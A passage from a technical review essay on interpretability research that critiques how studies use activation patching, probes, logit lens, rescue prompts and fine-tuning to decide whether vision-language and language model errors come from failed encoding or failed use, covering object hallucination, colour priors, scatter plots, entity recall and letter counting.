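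The choice of donors undermines that conclusion. Suppose a photograph shows a chair, but the model wrongly answers no when asked whether it does. Zhang required a donor run with the opposite right answer, which the model had answered correctly, so the donor must be a run in which the model rightly said no. The patch therefore copies a "no" state into a run that already says no, and Zhang counts a success only if the answer changes to yes. Such a patch should produce no successes even if the middle layers completely controlled the answer.

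Zhang adopted this rule because a donor that correctly answered "yes" might simply transfer its own "yes", and we would learn nothing about the recipient's encoding. An opposite donor avoids this problem when there are many possible answers, because its answer can differ from both the recipient's correct answer and the wrong answer it gave. When there are only two possible answers, the donor's answer has to match one of them.

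Each patch also replaced the values at only one position: the marker at the start of the sequence, the last visual token or the last text token. The finer tests replaced the output of only one attention unit at that position. Information about a chair may be spread over dozens of visual tokens, and nearly all of them kept their original values.

The number of patches Zhang ran is also unclear. The paper gives 12,600 runs for the test of Qwen's attention units, as the product of 21 layers, 3 positions, 32 units and 50 pairs, but that product is 100,800. The paper's layer range for Qwen, from 10 to 21, contains 12 layers rather than 21. An appendix also mentions one successful flip in this test, although the main text reports none.

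Patching one attention unit in InternVL3 changed the answer in 13 of 50 pairs, and in 16 of 50 in a second sample. Since the donors carried the answer that the recipients already gave, these flips can't have come from copying the right answer. Patching in random values of the same size flipped 7 of 50 answers. More likely, the patches disturbed a unit that had been supporting the wrong answer.

### What the middle layers were showing

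The high rate of encoded answers is also open to doubt. A single hit in any of 12 to 21 layers is enough to count an answer as encoded, and only two answers, yes and no, are plausible. If an independent coin toss chose between them as the top word at each layer, 12 layers would produce at least one hit in 99.98% of errors. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so this calculation greatly exaggerates the problem, but the rule still makes hits easy to get.

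The difference between wrong "no" and wrong "yes" answers raises a more specific worry. Zhang reports that 95 to 100% of wrong "no" answers had a middle layer favouring "yes", while under 5% of wrong "yes" answers had one favouring "no". All 148 of LLaVA's wrong "no" answers were hits, and its overall rate of 74.5% across 200 errors means that only one of its 52 wrong "yes" answers was. A lens that showed "yes" in the middle layers whatever the photograph contained would give almost the same figures. Qwen's counts fit this explanation less well because 18 of its 42 wrong "yes" answers were hits, which also conflicts with the reported figure of under 5%. Counting how often the lens shows "yes" for absent objects that the model correctly rejects would test the explanation directly.

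The same doubt applies to an experiment in which Zhang added a middle layer's lens scores to LLaVA's final scores. This corrected 122 of 142 encoded-but-disconnected errors and none of 51 prior-override errors. If the middle layers favour "yes" regardless of the image, adding their scores will turn "no" into "yes", which corrects exactly the errors in the first group. Adding the scores also corrected 6 of 7 perception failures, in which the middle layers supposedly didn't contain the answer. Zhang does not claim that the method improves overall accuracy.

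### When the language prior overrides the image

Zhang measured general tendencies to say yes or no, but a language prior can also concern a particular object. Most text describes bananas as yellow, so a model shown a blue banana may call it yellow. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (April 2026), by Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, examines this conflict between prior and image in ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 493 photographs of objects with altered colours.

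Their probe results showed that encoding strength hardly predicted which answers were right. The closest comparison is between successes and failures within one model. In InternVL2, a probe a tenth of the way through the layers gave the true colour an average probability of 0.958 when the model followed the image and 0.961 when it followed the prior. The two averages differed by at most 0.03 in each of the seven smaller models. The researchers acknowledge that probes trained on specific attributes would test more directly whether the models encode the colour itself rather than something correlated with it, which might include traces of the editing.

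The gap between the scores for "blue" and "yellow" after the final layer predicted success, with a correlation of 0.85 across the seven models. But this gap determines the answer, so the correlation is little help in finding where in the network the wrong color came to score higher.

For the patching experiments, the recipient was a run on the blue banana and the donor a run on the ordinary yellow one. The researchers patched shortly before the layer where "blue" typically overtakes "yellow" at the last position, and counted answers that changed from the true colour to the usual one. Patching the last position alone changed 0 to 1% of answers. These are some of the results for other positions, in 100 photographs per model:

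| Model | All positions | Visual tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| InternVL2 8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

The figures for all positions, which range from 60 to 84 across nine models, don't show that the chosen layer controls the answer, although the researchers take them as confirmation that it does. If the two versions of a photograph produce the same number of visual tokens, copying every position amounts to showing the model the yellow banana, and the result should be the same at any layer.

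The figures for visual tokens alone are more informative because the last position and the question keep their original states. They show that, at this depth, the later layers still get the colour largely from the visual tokens. Patching the last position did nothing because the later layers could get "blue" from those tokens again, so the null result doesn't mean that the last position never matters.

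In the smaller Qwen2-VL, 25 of the 82 changes occurred only when the researchers replaced visual and text tokens together. The text tokens evidently carried some of the colour information, but replacing them alone had no effect while the visual tokens still indicated blue. Salazar and colleagues found the same with object naming, where the question's tokens affected the answer only once the image no longer supplied a competing one.

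These results concern cases where the model follows the image. The donor was always the ordinary photograph, so a patch could only push an answer towards the prior. The researchers point out that none of their 900 patched runs changed from "yellow" to "blue", and describe this as evidence of a one-way causal effect. But the donor photograph showed a yellow banana, so it could not supply the information needed for "blue", and the result does not show what would rescue a failed run.

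The steering experiments do test whether changing the internal state can rescue wrong answers. The researchers averaged the internal states for altered and ordinary photographs, took the difference between the two averages, and added it at every position while the model answered questions about 293 new photographs. A more selective version instead changed 100 learned features of the state. At the best layer for each of three models, the two methods raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. The largest gain for InternVL2 came from correcting 14 of about 48 errors while making 3 right answers wrong.

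These gains are modest and hard to interpret. Every test photograph had an unusual colour, so a general push away from the usual answer could help even if the model made no better use of the image. Steering InternVL2 worked best at layer 3 and had almost no effect near the layer where the two answers cross over. A change at layer 3 strengthens the colour signal itself. If that corrects errors, the signal in some failed runs may have been readable by a probe but too weak for the later layers to use. Those errors are harder to describe as purely failures of arbitration.

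### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

Both studies find that middle layers often contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Zhang argues that this information is disconnected from the output, while Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that it is connected but the prior outweighs it. Both would be use failures, but fixing the first would require a new route from the information to the answer, and fixing the second would require giving the information more influence on the existing route.

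Counting changed answers can't separate these possibilities, but changes in the scores can. Take a blue banana that the model calls yellow, and copy in the visual tokens from the yellow version of the same photograph. The answer will almost certainly stay "yellow". If the blue was contributing, however, the score for "blue" should fall relative to "yellow". Invented log odds of "blue" over "yellow" show the pattern to look for:

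| Run on the blue banana | Before the patch | After the patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +2 | −4 | −6 |
| Wrong answer, blue outweighed | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| Wrong answer, blue disconnected | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Patching the visual tokens as they enter the language model is equivalent to comparing the scores for the two photographs, so no patching is needed at that point. Patching is useful for finding where the effect disappears. The experiment should therefore repeat the comparison at every layer, with separate patches for the visual tokens, the question's tokens and the last position, as Salazar and colleagues did. Their study included only pairs of images that the model got right, so the new experiment would also need failed and successful runs from the same model, matched for object and colour. Patching all positions would check the method, since it should always reproduce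 the donor's answer.

The design also needs donors that could correct an error. One would be a slightly different photograph of a blue banana that the model gets right. If copying its visual tokens corrects the failed run, the two sets of tokens must differ in a way that affects the later layers, even if a probe decodes "blue" from both. Another donor would be a green banana that the model correctly calls green. If copying its state at the last position produces "green", the patch transferred the donor's answer. If the answer is still "yellow", the patch did not override the prior. "Blue" would be the most informative result, because neither the donor nor the original run gave that answer, so the colour must have come from the recipient's own encoding. Patching in random values of the same size at the same position would test whether any disturbance there could also produce "blue".

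## Evidence from supplying correct information or retraining one part

Activation patching copies internal values that people can't read. An investigator can also give a model the missing information in plain words, or retrain only one part of it, and see which errors disappear.

### What a rescue can show

Suppose a vision-language model is given a scatter plot and gets the distance between two points wrong. The model has to find both points, read their coordinates and calculate the distance. If someone types the correct coordinates into the prompt and the model then gives the right distance, it can do the calculation, and the error probably came from reading the coordinates. But reading them involves the vision encoder, the projector and the language-model layers that take in the visual tokens. The typed coordinates bypass all of these, so the test doesn't show which of them failed.

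If the error remains after the model is given the correct information, the calculation may be at fault, or the model may be unable to use the information in that form. Nushi and colleagues had people correct each part of a captioning system, and could directly replace a faulty word list with a corrected one. In a VLM, however, nobody can write a corrected visual token by hand, so the correct information is usually given as text, which enters the model by a different route from the information it replaces.

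Retraining can give a firmer result. Let the model's answer for an image x be g(s(x)), where s is the encoder and g is everything after it. If engineers retrain g, leave s unchanged, and find that the model performs better on new images, then s(x) must have contained information that the old g didn't use. Retraining s and leaving g unchanged is less informative, because an improvement could mean that the old encoder left something out, or only that the new one presents the same information in a form that g can use.

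### Reading coordinates from scatter plots

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) combined rescues with probes and patching in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*. They generated 768 scatter plots with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points, each with its own combination of shape and colour. Their 3,968 questions asked for the number of points, the position of one point, the distance between two points, the point with the highest or lowest value on an axis, or the mean position. LLaMA-3.2 11B answered 55% correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 7B 55.7% and InternVL3 14B 69.3%. On the counting questions, all three models were always right when the plot had one point and always wrong when it had 16.

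To see which encoder values the answers depend on, the researchers ran a model on two slightly different plots and copied the vectors for the patches containing a point from one run into the other. At the start of the encoder, this always produced the answer for the plot the vectors came from, because swapping those patches there amounts to swapping the pictures. This worked less often in deeper layers. Copying a whole layer worked better than copying only the patches with points or only the other patches, so information about a point evidently spreads across the image as the encoder processes it.

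The researchers then asked the models to list the coordinates of every point. LLaMA-3.2 got 91% right on the simplest plots but only 20% on plots with more points. LLaVA-OneVision peaked at 60% on plots with two points and also fell to 20%, while InternVL3 stayed close to perfect. In one example with eight points, a model put the red star where the red circle was and the blue triangle where the blue square was. It may have read real positions from the plot and attached them to the wrong points.

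Each model answered the questions in three ways: freely, after listing the coordinates itself, and after receiving a correct list. Correct coordinates substantially improved the answers of LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, whereas their own lists helped little or did harm, so the improvement came from the correct values rather than from merely having a list. InternVL3, which already read coordinates well, changed little. Improvement on questions about one point's position is trivial because the correct list contains the answer, but questions about distances and means still require a calculation. The models made some mistakes even with correct coordinates, and these must have arisen after the reading step.

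Probes helped narrow down where the reading went wrong. The researchers trained 16 probes at each layer, one for every combination of shape and colour, and tested them on pairs of x and y values absent from the training data. In the encoder layers that feed the language model, the probes located every point correctly in all three VLMs. Their accuracy was lower in the language model's layers. It dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and never recovered, rose in LLaMA-3.2 after the language model received the encoder's output but didn't reach the encoder's level, and stayed fairly high in InternVL3.

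Tartaglini and colleagues infer by elimination that the errors arise in the handover between vision and language. The encoder represents the coordinates, and the language model can calculate with them when it receives them as text, so the fault should lie in between. If we draw the boundary between representation and use at the encoder's output, these errors are use failures.

However, "in between" covers several possibilities. A probe trained on red squares does not have to identify which point the words "red square" refer to, but the model does. The language model could confuse the star with the circle at that step, even if the projector had passed on all the information. The lower probe accuracy could also mean that the language model holds the coordinates in a nonlinear form, and the researchers suggest that it processes them nonlinearly.

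### When correct information does harm

The same researchers also made plots with 16 to 128 points and asked about overall patterns: how strong a correlation was, which cluster a point belonged to, what kind of curve fitted the data, and which point was an outlier. The models never listed coordinates unprompted for these questions, and giving them a correct list lowered their accuracy.

The list was accurate and complete, so its form presumably caused the harm. A curve that is obvious in a picture is hard to find in 128 pairs of numbers. Someone who ran only this test might have concluded that the models can't reason about correlations, even though they did better with the picture alone. When supplying correct information doesn't fix an error, the later stages may still work well on information in its usual form.

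Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples raised overall accuracy on both sets of tasks from 54.2% to 77.7% for LLaMA-3.2, from 59.4% to 77.9% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 67.1% to 85.9% for InternVL3. Tartaglini and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign of fundamental limits in how current VLMs are built. The results for the five basic tasks suggest a more mixed explanation:

| Task | LLaMA-3.2, before and after | LLaVA-OneVision, before and after | InternVL3, before and after |
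|---|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 63.5%, 99.3% | 65.8%, 86.8% | 63.9%, 100% |
| Position | 63.9%, 91.7% | 41.9%, 88.0% | 91.5%, 99.2% |
| Distance | 56.6%, 87.3% | 33.8%, 36.3% | 69.7%, 87.7% |
| Highest or lowest point | 50.8%, 68.1% | 66.3%, 65.2% | 80.5%, 88.5% |
| Mean position | 43.5%, 50.5% | 52.5%, 94.2% | 22.0%, 93.3% |

After fine-tuning, LLaVA-OneVision gave 88% of positions correctly. If it read two points independently at that rate and calculated perfectly, it would get at least 77% of distances right, but it got 36.3%. Most of its remaining distance errors therefore seem to come from not using coordinates that it can read. Before fine-tuning, it never wrote out coordinates when answering distance questions, and it may still not have done so afterward.

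Results from other models are also evidence against a fixed limit. Gemma 3 12B averaged 83.8% on the basic tasks without fine-tuning, more than the fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2 or LLaVA-OneVision, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 95.4%. GPT-5 gave every position correctly but only 19.7% of the means. Missing coordinates can't explain its low score on the means, but the way it rounded or formatted its answers might.

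### Bypassing the language model

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared what a vision encoder can do alone and inside a VLM. They used four encoders, each connected to the same language model by a projector. The VLMs' developers had trained only the projector, so each encoder was identical in both settings.

One of the six tasks, low-level matching, uses two photographs of the same scene in different light or from different viewpoints. A dot marks a place in one photograph, and the task is to choose which of four lettered dots marks the same place in the other. To answer from the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vector at the first dot with its vectors at the four candidates and chose the most similar. This requires no training, so the worry that a probe has learned the task itself doesn't apply. Only the depth task needed a trained readout. These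 are the results for the encoder DINOv2:

| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Full VLM | Full VLM, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same place in two photographs | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Same part of two similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Which object is closer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
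| Which image shows a different object | 32.5% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

DINOv2 was the best of the four encoders on five tasks when used alone, but the VLM built on it was not the best on any of them. Judging the encoders by the VLMs' answers would therefore have ranked them wrongly.

The comparison somewhat favours the encoder, because Fu and colleagues gave the readout the locations of the dots, whereas the VLM had to find the dots and read their letters in a small image that contained both photographs. This may partly explain the 65-point gap on the first task. To check whether the information reached the language model, they applied the same readout to the projector's output and the language model's layers. It mostly still worked, although its performance fell sharply in the last layer on some tasks. They also trained up to ten extra vectors to put in front of the prompt, in case the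 wording was the problem, but this helped little.

### What blank images reveal

The researchers replaced the photographs with a blank image and asked the same questions. The VLM did worse with the real image than with the blank one on two of the tasks, and about equally well on two others. It also chose each of the letters A, B, C and D about as often in both cases, which suggests that the language model's biases largely determined the answers.

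Similar totals don't prove that the model ignored the image, because it could choose A for 60% of questions both with and without the photographs, but for different questions. A blank-image test also can't distinguish a VLM with a useless encoder from one that ignores a good encoder, since both would produce the same result. The encoder scores highly when tested on its own, which makes a failure to use its output the better explanation here.

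### Retraining each part

Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task. They adjusted 16.7 million parameters each time, so that the largest part wouldn't have an advantage from its size. Fine-tuning the language model helped most on most tasks. It helped less with finding the image that shows a different object, perhaps because the training images differed from the test images.

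Fine-tuning the language model also did most to correct the preference for certain letters. The researchers measured this by the total variation distance between the model's answers and the right ones:

distance = ½ × the sum over letters of |share of answers − share of right answers|

A model that always chose A when the four letters were equally common would have a distance of 0.75. On the task of matching places in two photographs, the distance was 0.494 before fine-tuning, 0.500 after fine-tuning the encoder, 0.364 after fine-tuning the projector and 0.121 after fine-tuning the language model.

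Part of the gain in accuracy may come from this change in habits, since a model that scores 17% would reach 25% just by spreading its guesses evenly. Testing the fine-tuned model on blank images would show how much of the gain this explains. Any further gain must come from information already in the visual tokens, because the encoder and projector didn't change. The fine-tuned language model also paid more attention to the marked dots, especially in its fourth layer, which suggests that the original had trouble finding them.

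Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the limiting factor. It wasn't using information that was there, so these are use failures in the sense used so far, but that doesn't show that the language model was the faulty part. Fine-tuning may have taught it to read an awkward format that a better-trained projector would have avoided. Retraining equal numbers of parameters in each part doesn't settle this either, because the same number may improve performance more in one part than in another.

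### A later stage that compensates

A language model can sometimes make up for a poor encoding without retraining. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, in 567 photographs. An ear is hard to recognise in isolation, so the vectors for its patches need information from the rest of the cat. The researchers blocked this information flow in the vision encoder, the language model or both, and used the logit lens to measure how highly the word "ear" ranked when decoded from the ear's visual tokens.

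Blocking it in the language model made little difference, because the encoder had already interpreted the ear. Blocking it in both made the scores collapse. When the researchers blocked it only in the encoder, the scores largely recovered in the language model's layers, most clearly in the largest model. The language model could still use information about the cat from the other visual tokens to interpret the ear.

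The recovery doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, since the information was missing only from the ear's tokens. But it complicates attribution, because an encoder can have a defect that causes few errors when the language model compensates for it. If engineers replace the language model with one that compensates less well, more errors will appear, and the new language model will look like their cause. The study measured how the tokens ranked words rather than how the models answered questions, so the effect on answers may be smaller.

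### Recognition that comes too late

Some errors occur even though the model can identify what is in the picture and can recall the relevant fact. For example, a vision-language model may name Robin Williams in a photograph, and name his spouse when the question mentions him by name, but fail when asked for the spouse of "the subject of this image". It has to identify the person and then recall the fact, which can fail if the layers that recall the fact come before the person has been identified.

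Researchers first described this problem in text models. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon as the performer, then Yoko Ono as his spouse. They found that Lennon's identity typically appeared in early layers, at the word "Imagine", and the final answer in later layers, at the last position. If Lennon's identity emerges too late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his spouse.

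Back-patching copies a model's state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and then lets the model continue, which gives the information another pass through the layers in between. It was tested on prompts that a model had answered incorrectly even though it could answer each step separately. It produced the right answer in 32 to 66% of these cases, depending on the model and position.

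This count is generous because one working pair of layers was enough for a success, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Still, a model is unlikely to produce a specific name by chance, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the successes. The direct evidence on timing is mixed. Intermediate answers like "Lennon" appeared later in failed prompts than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Biran and colleagues, and later researchers, found that upper layers often don't use the intermediate answer even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

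Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, looked for the same problem with photographs. They asked only about people, landmarks, logos and paintings that a model could identify. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of the questions correctly when given the name and 27.6% when given only the picture. Qwen2-VL answered 47.6% and 43.3% correctly. When asked for someone's spouse or parent, the models often named the person in the photograph instead, as if they had stopped after identifying that person.

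The researchers then replaced the visual tokens' states at one layer with those from a photograph of a different subject. When they did this at any layer up to 14 of LLaVA's 32, the model always named the new subject. It usually named the original subject only when they made the replacement at about layer 20 or later. The positions after the visual tokens therefore get the decisive information about the subject's identity from those tokens around or after the middle of the network, which leaves few layers for recalling facts.

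Another result from Cohen and colleagues complicates this explanation. In two related models, they stopped updating the visual tokens at an early layer and checked which subjects the model could still identify. If late identification caused the lost accuracy, accuracy should have fallen less for the subjects identified early. It fell slightly more, by 18.2 percentage points against 15.4 in one model and 18.3 against 17.0 in the other. They suggest that the identity may be available early at the visual tokens but reach the question's tokens late, in which case accuracy would depend on when it arrives there.

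*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 14 VLMs recalled facts about subjects shown in pictures with how well the same language models, or the same VLMs, did from text alone. The comparison excluded questions where the VLM misidentified the subject. Eleven VLMs did worse from pictures, although four of those gaps were under five percentage points. The largest gaps were in LLaVA-style models, where probes on the question's tokens could identify the subject only from the middle layers onwards. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which had little or no gap, probes could identify it from the first layers.

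To try to correct errors in three LLaVA-style models, the researchers ran the original language model on the subject's name, saved the outputs of its early MLPs, and copied them into those models' early layers. This corrected 35% of the errors they tested, compared with 16% when they copied the same outputs to a random position and 13% when they used back-patching.

The 35% fits the timing explanation but may overstate how much timing matters. Early MLPs help retrieve facts about a subject, so the copied values may have contained the answer as well as the subject's identity. The method also chose the position that most favoured the language model's own answer, an advantage that the random version lacked. The weak result for back-patching is harder to explain by timing alone, because moving the model's own late information to earlier layers should help if lateness is the only problem. The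 information may also be in a form that the early layers can't use.

Letting a model reason in writing is a simpler remedy. Once it has written "Robin Williams", the name goes through every layer, as it would if the user had typed it. With written reasoning, Pixtral-12B improved from 36% to 48% on pictures and only from 41% to 45% on text, which closed the gap. LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't benefit, partly because its written answers became less orderly.

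Errors of timing are hard to classify as either encoding failures or use failures. Suppose a model recalls facts about people in layers 3 to 8 but identifies the person in a photograph only at layer 15. If the boundary between encoding and use is set before layer 3, a simple probe there may not find the identity, and the error looks like an encoding failure. If the boundary is set after layer 15, the error counts as a use failure, because the identity is clearly present but doesn't lead to the right answer. The encoder may have captured the face accurately, and the model's weights contain the fact. The model could avoid the error by identifying the person earlier or by having the same facts available in later layers.

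It is unclear how much this problem matters in newer models. *GraphSeer* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B could name the subject for 35% of questions on one benchmark and 47% on another, but answered only 6% and 11% correctly from the photograph. Naming the subject in the question raised its accuracy to 8% and 14%, so most of the errors had another cause, such as not knowing the fact. The small improvement may also come partly from questions whose subject the model hadn't recognised.

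### Matching remedies to errors

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, turned such comparisons into a procedure for sorting errors. They tested four VLMs on questions about plants and animals and about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. First they replaced each image with a white canvas and removed every question that any of the models could still answer. They then made four checks:

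1. Does the model recognise the subject? It has to say yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones.
2. Would a clearer image help? The original photographs were mostly clear, so the researchers blurred or otherwise degraded images until the model stopped recognising the subject.
3. If the model recognises the subject, does it answer the original question correctly?
4. If not, does it answer correctly when the question names the subject?

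An error that disappears at the last check is classed as an "unrecallable fact", and one that remains is classed as an "unknown fact". The table excludes the degraded images because the researchers chose how many there were.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Subject not recognised | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
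| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Correct answer | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

The recognition check can err in both directions. A model that is usually right about each name may still misjudge one of the four, so some recognised subjects will count as unrecognised. A model can also pass by ruling out three randomly chosen insects without knowing which moth it is looking at. If telling the model the moth's name then produces the right answer, the error counts as an unrecallable fact, although the problem may have been imprecise recognition.

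Vo and colleagues next trained probes to predict the outcome before the VLM answered, and used the prediction to choose a remedy. GPT-5 repaired the image, identified the subject, rewrote the question to include the name the VLM had given, or supplied relevant facts. When the VLM answered again, accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points, for example from 30.1% to 64.3% for Qwen3-VL on the celebrities and landmarks.

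These large gains are weak evidence that the diagnoses were right. Most of the improvement generally came from supplying facts, which may include the answer itself, and reading the answer can help a model whatever caused its error. The probes also barely distinguished facts the model did not know from facts it knew but could not recall, scoring 53.5 on a measure of precision and recall where random guessing scored 49.8.

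The researchers caution that their labels are not causal ground truth and that an error may have more than one source. They measure their gains against a baseline of no help. One could test the diagnoses by deliberately giving some questions the wrong remedy. If supplying facts corrected unrecallable-fact errors as often as naming the subject did, the labels would not reliably identify what had gone wrong. The distinction would have better support if, on new wordings of the questions, naming the subject corrected unrecallable-fact errors but rarely corrected unknown-fact errors.

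## A test case: language models that miscount letters

The word "strawberry" contains three r's, but language models have often answered two. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that most models from 2024 miscounted letters about half the time. The mistake is a convenient test of the methods described so far because the input is one word and anyone can check the answer.

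The usual explanation places the fault in the input representation. In LiFO's *Γιατί η AI της Google δεν μπορεί να γράψει σωστά*, a Greek news report about Google's search tool, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, explains that a model processes the word "the" only as a pattern of information and doesn't necessarily identify the letters T, H and E. On this view, miscounting is an encoding failure, because the tokens for "strawberry" represent the fruit but not the word's spelling.

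### Letter counts add up across tokens

Boman shows that splitting a word into tokens doesn't by itself lose the count. If the tokens joined in order reproduce the word, every letter belongs to exactly one token, so

r's in the word = r's in token 1 + r's in token 2 + …

When no space comes before "strawberry", GPT-4o's tokeniser splits it into "st", "raw" and "berry", which contain 0, 1 and 2 r's, for a total of 3. After a space, the whole word is a single token containing 3 r's. The proof covers the unaccented English letters, but it can fail for a character such as "é", which some tokenisers divide between two tokens.

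A model could therefore count letters with a table of how often each letter occurs in each token, plus some way of adding the entries. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the table would need about 3.3 million entries to cover the 26 lower-case letters, which is small for a model with 8 billion parameters. If the tokeniser doesn't alter the text, two words with different numbers of r's always produce different tokens, so the input never forces the model to give them the same count.

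This argument shows that exact counting is possible, but not that any model has learned the table. Boman reports no experiments but proposes three hypotheses: accuracy changes when the same word is split into different tokens, accuracy falls as words get longer or letters repeat more often, and a correct spelling in the context improves the count while a corrupted one makes it worse.

### Which words models get wrong

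Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on questions built from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. The models had to reply with only a number. Their average accuracy across four tasks was 50.3%. They did much better at counting a given letter, averaging 77.3%, and GPT-4o reached 89.5%. They did worst at giving the position of a letter, averaging 43.6% for its first occurrence and 32.4% for its last.

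Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly a right answer correlated with various properties of the word. These are the averages for letter counting:

| Property | Correlation with a right answer |
|---|---|
| True count of the letter | −0.31 |
| Word length | −0.21 |
| Characters per token | −0.14 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 |

Models did worse when the letter occurred more often, while the number of tokens barely mattered. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, since its errors depended on word length and hardly at all on the true count.

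The weak correlation with the number of tokens is limited evidence against the usual explanation, because all seven models take tokens as input. It suggests that splitting a word into three tokens instead of two makes little difference, but it can't show how well the same models would have counted if trained on single letters. Boman also cites 2024 work by Tairan Fu and others in which errors did correlate with the number of tokens, as well as with word length and repeated letters.

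The correlation with the true count has two possible explanations. Counting to three may be harder than counting to one, or a model may be biased toward low numbers. Most letters in a short word occur only once. If the correct answer were 1 for 80% of the questions, a model that always answered "1" would score 80%, and all its errors would fall on the higher counts. The models did tend to undercount, which fits a bias toward low numbers but would also happen if they failed to count some letters.

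Tokenisation seems to matter more for locating letters. GPT-4o located a letter correctly less often when the token containing it was longer, with correlations of about −0.25 on both position tasks. This makes sense, because a table of letter counts doesn't record where each letter is in a token.

### Giving a model separate letters

Xu and Ma (2024) tested the tokenisation explanation more directly in *LLM The Genius Paradox*. They forced the tokeniser to split each word into single letters, so that each r in "strawberry" had its own embedding. The models counted no better, and some did worse. Putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters didn't reliably help either. Xu and Ma conclude that tokenisation is not the cause.

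They also reject two other explanations. The first is that models have seen too little text written letter by letter. They found that models could still judge whether a film review was positive when it was split into separate characters, with only a small loss of accuracy. The second is that letters are harder to count in words with many different letters, as a theoretical result about embedding size suggests. GPT-4o and Llama 3 did no worse as the number of different letters rose, although their accuracy fell as words grew beyond about ten letters.

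A later experiment weakens two of these conclusions. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models general-knowledge questions split into single characters. At the best layer, the researchers could recover from the hidden states 51 to 97% of the tokens that ordinary tokenization would have produced. When they removed these rebuilt words from the early layers, accuracy fell substantially, so the models' answers had depended on them.

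A model that receives "strawberry" as separate letters may therefore soon recombine them into the word. That could explain why separating the letters didn't improve counting. It could also explain how a model judges a spelled-out review, since it may recover the words without ever reasoning about the letters.

Yang and colleagues didn't test letter counting, however, and a model that rebuilds a word still has a separate position for each letter. When every r has its own embedding, the input representation contains all three, so any remaining errors are failures to use that information. Errors on ordinary tokens could still have a different cause. A model trained on whole tokens may lack both the table of letter counts and practice in tallying separate letters, in which case supplying the letters would remove only one of two obstacles.

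### Where the spelling becomes readable

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, looked for letter information inside four models of about 7 billion parameters. They gave each model three examples of spelled-out words and had it spell single tokens of at least five letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of the tokens correctly, compared with 58.9% for Amber-6.7B.

Hiraoka and Inui trained small nonlinear classifiers to identify each letter of a token from its embedding, and tested them on tokens that weren't in the training data. In the three models with large vocabularies, the classifiers identified the first letter with more than 80% accuracy but did steadily worse on later letters. When the classifiers used hidden states from later layers instead of embeddings, accuracy rose sharply at what the paper calls a breakthrough layer, a little under halfway through LLaMA3-8B.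 The researchers conclude that embeddings don't fully encode a token's spelling and that later layers reconstruct it.

By this test, part of the spelling is missing from the input representation. By Boman's argument, none of it is missing, because an embedding identifies its token and a token has only one spelling, so later layers can store the spellings in their weights and look them up. A classifier can't do that for tokens it has never seen, so it succeeds only if embeddings represent letters in a way that carries over from one token to another. The same miscount could be an encoding failure by the classifier's test and a use failure by Boman's argument.

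The comparison between embeddings and later layers is also uneven. To read the third letter of "token" from a later layer, Hiraoka and Inui used a prompt that already contained "t o" and took the hidden state from which the model was about to produce "k". A classifier applied to that state can use the letters already written, and near the final layer it is close to reading the model's next output. The results show that the model finds each letter by the time it writes it, but not that it assembles the whole spelling when asked only for a count.

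### A count that probes can read

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied counting itself in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split equally among 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and around 40% for the versions trained to follow instructions.

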